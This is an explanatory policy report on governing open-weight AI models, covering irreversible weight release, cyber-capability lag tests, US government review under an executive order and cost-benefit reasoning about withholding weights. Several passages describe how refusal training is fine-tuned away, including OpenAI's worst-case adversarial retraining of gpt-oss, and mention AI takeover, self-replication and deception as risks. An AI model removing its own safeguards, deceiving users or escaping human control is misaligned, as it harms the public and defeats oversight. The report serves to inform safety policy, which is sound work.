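# Governing dangerous open-weight AI models: government review, emergency orders and accountability to elected officials

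## Open-weight models and why their release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training and that determine how it turns a request into an answer. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. A closed model's weights stay on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight.

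The difference between open and closed models became a matter of national security in 2026, when models grew much better at breaking into computer systems. A government that judges a closed model dangerous can go to one company and have the model changed or switched off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no company can change or switch off every copy. This raises the questions of which government powers still work on such a model and who checks the officials who use them.

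A model can be open-weight without being open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing information hardly affects how dangerous a model is, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain it.

### What a developer gives up

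Developers try to prevent misuse with guardrails, which are training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, which it launched in August 2026, to reject malicious tasks, and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring are separate software, which anyone running a private copy can leave out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the same is true of open-weight models in general. Monitoring, filters and bans on users all depend on control over access, which the developer loses once the weights are published.

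Refusal training is released with a model's weights, but further training can weaken or erase it. This is because the tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Others remove the guardrails deliberately. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, that had been altered to remove every guardrail. People can use these copies without knowing how to remove guardrails themselves.

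Better refusal training does little to change this. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that the model may be harder to trick with cleverly worded requests than other Chinese open-weight models, but said that users who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

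A developer therefore loses most of its later options on the day it publishes.

| What the developer may want to do later | Closed model | Open-weight model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Can inspect requests and look for misuse | Sees only the customers of its own online service |
| Patch a weakness | Changes the model for every user at once | Can publish a better version, but old copies go on working |
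| Shut out a user | Closes the account | Cannot reach a person who runs a copy |
| Suspend the model | Switches off the service | Switches off its own service and no one else's |
| Withdraw the model | Stops offering it and keeps the weights private | Can delete its own download page; other copies remain |

Events in June 2026 illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight releases. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the government acted. The model came under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and share it. Sixteen days later, the American chip maker Nvidia was offering it on its own service, with a notice that Nvidia had neither developed the model nor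 owned it (NVIDIA, 2026). By then, Z.ai could have closed its own service and deleted its own files, but Nvidia's copy would have kept running.

The release of a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that copies will remain, but how easily people can use those copies can still change. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. If the big hosts dropped a very large model, many casual users would lose access in practice, but a criminal group or foreign intelligence service with its own servers could keep using it.

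### Who publishes open-weight models, and how far behind they are

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that at least seven Chinese developers release strong ones. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are the best known. Outside China, the French company Mistral publishes Mistral Large 4, Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, and Nvidia publishes Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo.

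The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models is often measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, because the method counts only publicly available models and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

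It also averages over very different skills. In the results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, above every closed model listed. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, the best open-weight score was Ergo's 20.5%, against 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. If that is right, the public coding scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Open models also differ widely from one another. On Amazon's private software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%, Mistral Large 4 39.4%, Muse Spark Open 28.1% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 4.1%, against 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A rule for all open-weight models would therefore cover systems with very different capabilities.

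### The lag in hacking ability

For a security official, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability matters more than how far they lag in general, because the cyber lag sets roughly how long defenders have to prepare. While only closed models can carry out a certain kind of attack, their developers can watch for it and let trusted defenders use the model first. That protection ends when an open-weight model can carry out the same kind of attack.

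AISI's first published estimate of this period, in July 2026, was four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. One of the two kinds of test behind the new estimate was a set of 70 short tasks in fields such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

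The upper end of the estimate comes from "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result on them is evidence only about weakly protected networks. However, AISI probably underrated the open models a little, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

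Price narrows the practical gap further, because an attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can afford many more attempts. At advertised rates, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The July figure came with an important reservation. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded in April 2026, and no one could yet tell whether open models would match them after the same delay. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still put Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. In October, Barry's *Open-weight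 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some of the underlying scores come from only a few tests.

By December an open-weight model had reached a comparable level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new and better-protected ranges. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, so the July estimate had broadly held. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. A steady lag offers little reassurance while frontier models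 improve this quickly, because the open models that follow five months later are far more capable than those released a year before.

### What open weights are good for

Critics of particular releases acknowledge that open-weight models have benefits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with open ones, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also agreed with an industry letter that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

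The most obvious benefit of open models is cost. Users who run one themselves pay only for computing, and open models tend to be cheap even as paid services. Mozilla put the best one three points behind the closed leader on a general index in September 2026, at 60% of the price. Open models also help with privacy, because a hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines and send no data to a supplier. Researchers can look inside an open model and alter it, which a closed service rarely allows, and AISI's own safety researchers depend on such access for part of their work. Some uses would hardly exist without open models. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without any signal.

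Once a customer has a copy of an open-weight model, the provider cannot change it, raise its price or retire it. A firm that had built its products on Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026, while a firm running GLM-5.2 on its own servers did not face that risk. This independence from the supplier is the benefit most closely tied to the danger, because it also prevents the provider from recalling a model that proves dangerous, and no rule can take that independence away from criminals while preserving it for everyone else.

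The economic value of all this is uncertain. CFG found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so it reasoned from open-source software and open science. The effect on security is also disputed. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have strong defensive tools, not only the partners of a few closed developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) accepted that the model could help defenders but judged that its weak safeguards gave attackers significantly more capability. Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders. He gives biology as the worrying case, because a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

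### Where a government can act

A government has five points at which it can intervene, and they fall roughly in the order of a model's life.

1. **Finding of danger.** Someone has to test the model and decide that it is dangerous. Timing is critical. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. With Kimi K3 the testers were quicker, or luckier: Moonshot first offered the model as an online service, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before the date announced for the weights.
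2. **Release.** Officials can ask or order a developer to wait, to add protections or to keep the weights private. This is the only point at which a restriction can keep a model out of public hands altogether, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 concerns government testing at this stage. Developers sometimes delay by choice. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of checks with vetted security partners, as the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.
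3. **Distribution.** Once the weights are public, a government can turn to the hosts that store them or run the model for customers. It can also require a licence before a model goes abroad.
4. **Use.** The law can restrict who runs a model and for what purpose. Proposals to bar American companies from using Chinese models belong here, and Anthropic's objection to them is that the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses.
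5. **Defence.** A government can help the likely targets protect themselves, whoever published the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any open model could match it, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

In the United States, these tasks fall to several bodies. The Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive technology and also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, the body that tests models. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, knows a great deal about how attacks work because it intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators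 of services such as power and water defend their systems. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain measurements but no orders, so someone else must decide whether a score makes a model too dangerous to publish.

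## Deciding that a model is dangerous

Deciding that a model is too dangerous to publish takes more than a high score on a hacking test. Someone must also compare the model with what people can already use, set a limit on the added danger, and have the authority to apply that limit. Two officials can accept the same score and still disagree about release if one compares the model with the best closed systems and the other compares it with models anyone can download.

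The comparison gives the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails has almost no marginal risk in 2026, since many free models do the same. The first open model able to guide an amateur through making a virus would have a great deal. Marginal risk also depends on which models are in the baseline. An open release looks less harmful if the baseline includes closed models, on the ground that a skilled user can trick them into helping, than if it includes only open ones. Each release also raises the baseline, so a model that would have alarmed officials in January can add little risk by June.

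### The NTIA framework of 2024

The first federal design for such decisions came in July 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. President Biden had asked for a study of open-weight models in his 2023 executive order on AI. The central chapter of the study, NTIA's *Recommendations*, sets out a procedure in three steps:

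1. **Collect evidence** on what open models can do, what good and harm they cause, and how far they trail closed models.
2. **Compare the evidence with thresholds**, so that officials know when a risk has grown large enough to change policy.
3. **Act**, with a measure that suits the particular risk.

For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. NTIA put most weight on indicators that give early warning, because nobody can withdraw a capability once an open model has it. One such indicator is what closed models can do today, since open models will probably be able to do it later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". AISI's estimate of the delay for hacking is four to seven months.

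The responses ranged from a complete ban on distributing a model, through allowing it only as an online service, to measures that don't restrict the weights, such as controls on dangerous physical materials. For NTIA to support restricting weights, the marginal risks would have to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, so in close cases the weights would be released.

Based on the evidence available in 2024, NTIA recommended no restrictions, but it did not rule them out for the future. According to NTIA's *Conclusion*, too little was known about marginal risks and benefits to settle the matter either way. A ban then would also have stopped researchers from gathering the evidence needed for a later decision.

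NTIA's design had two large gaps. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and NTIA set no actual thresholds. It also showed why simple thresholds go out of date. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, the model's weights). Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, fell outside that definition but beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

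President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and only parts of NTIA's framework have survived. The testing institute NTIA had relied on became CAISI in June 2025 and still collects evidence about open models. Executive Order 14409 creates a threshold, but it covers only one kind of risk and is set in secret, whereas NTIA wanted test results made public as far as possible. The order doesn't mention NTIA's framework or list responses for when a model meets the threshold.

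### Testing what a hostile user could build

Testing the version that customers will use makes sense for a closed model, because the developer controls that version. But anyone can retrain an open model, so the released version may be less dangerous than any later one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though a determined attacker would train those refusals away.

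The paper describes how OpenAI's staff played the attacker before the company published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could retrain a finished one. They then trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, further with OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

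They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised questions, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program to retrieve a hidden string of text.

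The biology results show why the retrained model matters. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests.

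Hacking ability hardly changed. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Every model in the comparison, including o3, scored 0% on simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network.

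OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two standards OpenAI used to judge these results. Under the absolute standard, OpenAI asked whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Under the marginal standard, it asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

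OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but tested rival open models without retraining them, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. This bias makes the marginal finding more credible. The absolute finding is less certain because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the hacking data contained no examples of real, previously unknown flaws. A better-prepared attacker might have got more capability out of the model.

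Nobody outside the company had the power to stop the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four further sets of biology tests with OpenAI. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Özcan and colleagues object that the evaluation relied on OpenAI's own framework and on a baseline that keeps changing. Even good voluntary tests also cover only the developers who choose to run them. Özcan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

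### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test a foreign developer's open model without permission, because it can download the weights like anyone else. It has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, according to an article in Just Security, a journal of law and security policy. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, it rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

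In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI ran the model on its own servers and compared it with American models. It switched off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not hide their abilities.

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
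| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing faults in software (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Tests on which every model scores near the maximum cannot separate a strong model from a much stronger one. GLM-5.2 scored less than 40% of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench, but an official who looked only at the science questions would conclude that it had caught up with the frontier. Epoch AI found that such tests had also misled people about Mythos Preview, which looked close to GPT-5.5 until harder hacking tests arrived. Nathan Lambert argues in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects,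 that open models tend to match closed ones on well-known benchmarks sooner than they match them at varied practical work, though he finds hacking a harder case than earlier scares.

Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed, and it describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on misuse. This omission probably matters little for hacking, because the model never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without a stated criminal purpose, though it did refuse most of 30 openly malicious requests. The omission matters more for biology. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in greater detail, but CAISI graded only whether it complied and how much detail it gave. It is therefore unknown whether the answers were correct, and so whether they would help anyone make a weapon.

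The next model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI scored at 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report of the same month gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The worst outcome in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws in the test, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

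AISI's December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 ended that reassurance less than five months later. According to Martin, Kimi completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version that Mythos 5 did not finish. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but enough to show that the open model can complete the attack. Kimi did better on AISI's tests than any earlier open model, but it was still behind the best closed models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had by then broken into AISI's hardest network, where Kimi and Mythos 5 both failed.

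In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A letter from the office of Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, refers to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because companies use its reports to avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI still published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month.

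### The classified benchmark

CAISI publishes measurements but has no threshold for deciding that a model is dangerous, whereas the NSA has one that it keeps secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. CAISI has no role of its own, and its parent, the Commerce Department, is consulted only while the process is being designed.

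The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides whether particular models meet it, or does both. The sentence that gives the director the decision follows a clause about setting the threshold, and no separate sentence covers applying the threshold to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both tasks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) mentions only judging particular models.

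If the director does have both tasks, the same official sets the test standard and judges the results. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be less independent of the director than of the developers.

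Secrecy is plausibly justified, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published test, and realistic hacking tasks might reveal methods that the NSA uses itself. But it also prevents developers and the public from knowing how close a model is to the threshold. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the government has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its own result. Developers cannot opt out of the assessment, although the review that follows the benchmark is voluntary.

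It is uncertain whether the benchmark is relevant to open models. The order refers to "AI models" in general, and nothing in it prevents the NSA from testing weights it has downloaded. But Defense One reports that in August the White House told major developers the testing programme would leave out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant, Joseph Hoefer, who thought the programme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, because it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Writing in the legal publication *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unresolved questions.

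A threshold based only on hacking ability will also miss some dangerous models. In the gpt-oss tests, retraining improved the model's biology scores substantially but its hacking scores hardly at all, which is direct evidence that different dangers do not rise together. A specialised biological model might never come near a hacking threshold. NTIA gives the example of Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, and notes that some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters.

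Another gap is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. The NSA's test may capture part of this danger, because skill at hacking would help such a system escape. But it does not measure whether a model can speed up AI research or keep itself running without human help, or whether it tends to deceive its users. Ordinary tests may miss some behaviour altogether, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded about Chinese models in a joint report in November. Bills pending in Congress define catastrophe more broadly than hacking.

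### Greenblatt's argument about when to withhold weights

Most discussions of thresholds assume that a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons should stay closed. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that releasing such a model would do enormous harm but doubts that people worried about AI should campaign against its release.

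Greenblatt assumes that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and estimates that open models that significantly help amateurs would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, but Greenblatt's figure is about 100,000. That makes sense only if the rise is roughly three times as large or if even deadlier pandemics account for much of the total. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much.

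The argument for open release depends on a different benefit, which is that it might reduce a larger danger. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights might reduce that danger by letting researchers outside the big companies study and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. With eight billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so cutting the risk by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, which equals the expected deaths from a year of open release. But Greenblatt concedes that open models may also help outsiders build more powerful AI, and raising the risk by one part in 16,000 would double the year's toll.

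So the conclusion depends on small effects that nobody has measured. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the large DeepSeek models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is typical, publishing small models would bring most of the research benefit at far less risk. Greenblatt agreed that this was very uncertain. He also accepts that the case for open weights would weaken if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. Another reader doubted that enough terrorists want to kill on such a scale. Greenblatt answered that probabilities this low require only a few slightly competent attempts.

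Greenblatt does not recommend publishing such models, and thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it did so without a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed citizens' assembly. Greenblatt also recommends that companies test for the danger, remove virology data before training and press for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Greenblatt guesses that removing the data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no noticeable effect on the model's biology scores. That is a little discouraging, but halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it.

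Greenblatt thinks open release probably does more harm than good once models are capable enough. Two signs that a model has reached that level are that it makes AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or that it can copy itself and survive without human help. A model that significantly speeds up research on new biological weapons has probably reached it too, though Greenblatt is less sure. The hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409 doesn't directly measure any of these abilities.

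### An illustrative calculation

The example below is illustrative. Nobody has measured its probabilities or its benefits. Only the death toll of 30 million comes from Greenblatt, and the value of $5 million per life lies within Greenblatt's range. Suppose that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that officials must choose between publishing its weights and offering it only as a well-guarded online service. The yearly net benefit of publishing is

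net benefit = B − (p₁ − p₀) × D × V

where B is the extra benefit of open weights over the online service, p₁ is the yearly chance of a pandemic from an AI-assisted attack if the weights are public, p₀ is the chance if they are not, D is the number of deaths and V is the value placed on each life. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the marginal risk.

| | No comparable open model exists | A comparable open model is already public |
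|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic, weights withheld (p₀) | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic, weights published (p₁) | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Extra expected deaths a year | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Extra expected harm | $150 billion | $15 billion |
| Extra benefit (B) | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Net benefit of publishing | −$90 billion | +$5 billion |

The model is the same in both columns and would get the same score on any test. Publishing it would be expected to do more harm than good if it is the first of its kind, but slightly more good than harm if a similar model is already public. The total chance of a pandemic is higher in the second case, but this release accounts for little of it.

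The benefit, like the harm, must be measured as what the new model adds to those already available, which people who argue that a dangerous capability is "already out there" can easily forget. If an earlier open model gives users nine tenths of what the new one offers, the added benefit falls from $60 billion to $6 billion, and publishing does $9 billion more harm than good even in the second column. The result also depends on the value placed on a life. At $1 million per life, the harm in the first column falls to $30 billion, and the benefit of publishing exceeds it.

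The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon a comparable one will appear. Suppose that no comparable open model exists today but that another developer will publish one in five months whatever the government does. Withholding the first model then prevents only five months of added harm. It avoids about 12,500 expected deaths, valued at $62.5 billion, and gives up $25 billion in benefits. The delay is still worthwhile, and more so if defenders use it to prepare.

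The calculation changes again when two developers finish equivalent models in the same week. Each can reason that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds only 0.01 percentage points of risk and brings a net benefit of $5 billion. If both publish, the yearly chance of a pandemic rises from 0.02% to 0.13%, and the world is $85 billion a year worse off. A government should therefore stop both developers if it can, but if it can stop only one and the other will publish regardless, stopping that one loses the $5 billion net benefit.

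Small marginal risks can also add up. If a regulator approves every release with a marginal risk of 0.01 percentage points or less, ten releases could together add 30,000 expected deaths a year, the same number that made the single release in the first column unacceptable. Wallace and colleagues warned of this pattern when they judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, and urged developers to consider absolute risk too. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total danger from all open models and check each new release against how much of that limit is left.

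## Government review before release

A regulator can check a new model against a limit on danger only if it sees the model before the public does. In the United States, officials need the developer's consent to do this. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to submit their most capable models for review. The detailed framework that officials wrote in August leaves out open-weight models.

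### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, offers developers a procedure with three steps:

1. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides, using the classified benchmark.
2. **Access.** The developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. The terms must keep the model confidential, protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders.
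3. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose the organisations that will get the model early. The aim is partly to help the operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those operators.

The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It doesn't set how long only those partners have the model, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days to release the model publicly. The order also sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to forbid a release after a bad result.

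A further clause says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review took 60 days could not sue on the basis of the order.

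According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the voluntary design could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The briefing adds that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models before and after release. The order also gives the NSA a central role and the government a say in who gets a model first.

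*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but creates much of what such an agency would need. A later Congress or president could make the review compulsory without first developing a benchmark.

### How the government limited GPT-5.6 and then cleared it

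The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework, but the government had a new model to consider before then. OpenAI had been showing the government GPT-5.6, a closed model, for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

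OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Altman told employees in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that approval was going "customer by customer". The procedure was informal. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of companies and got feedback on it, and that OpenAI executives told reporters they could not share details of how the White House was deciding.

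On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI set the general launch for the next day, 13 days after the limited one.

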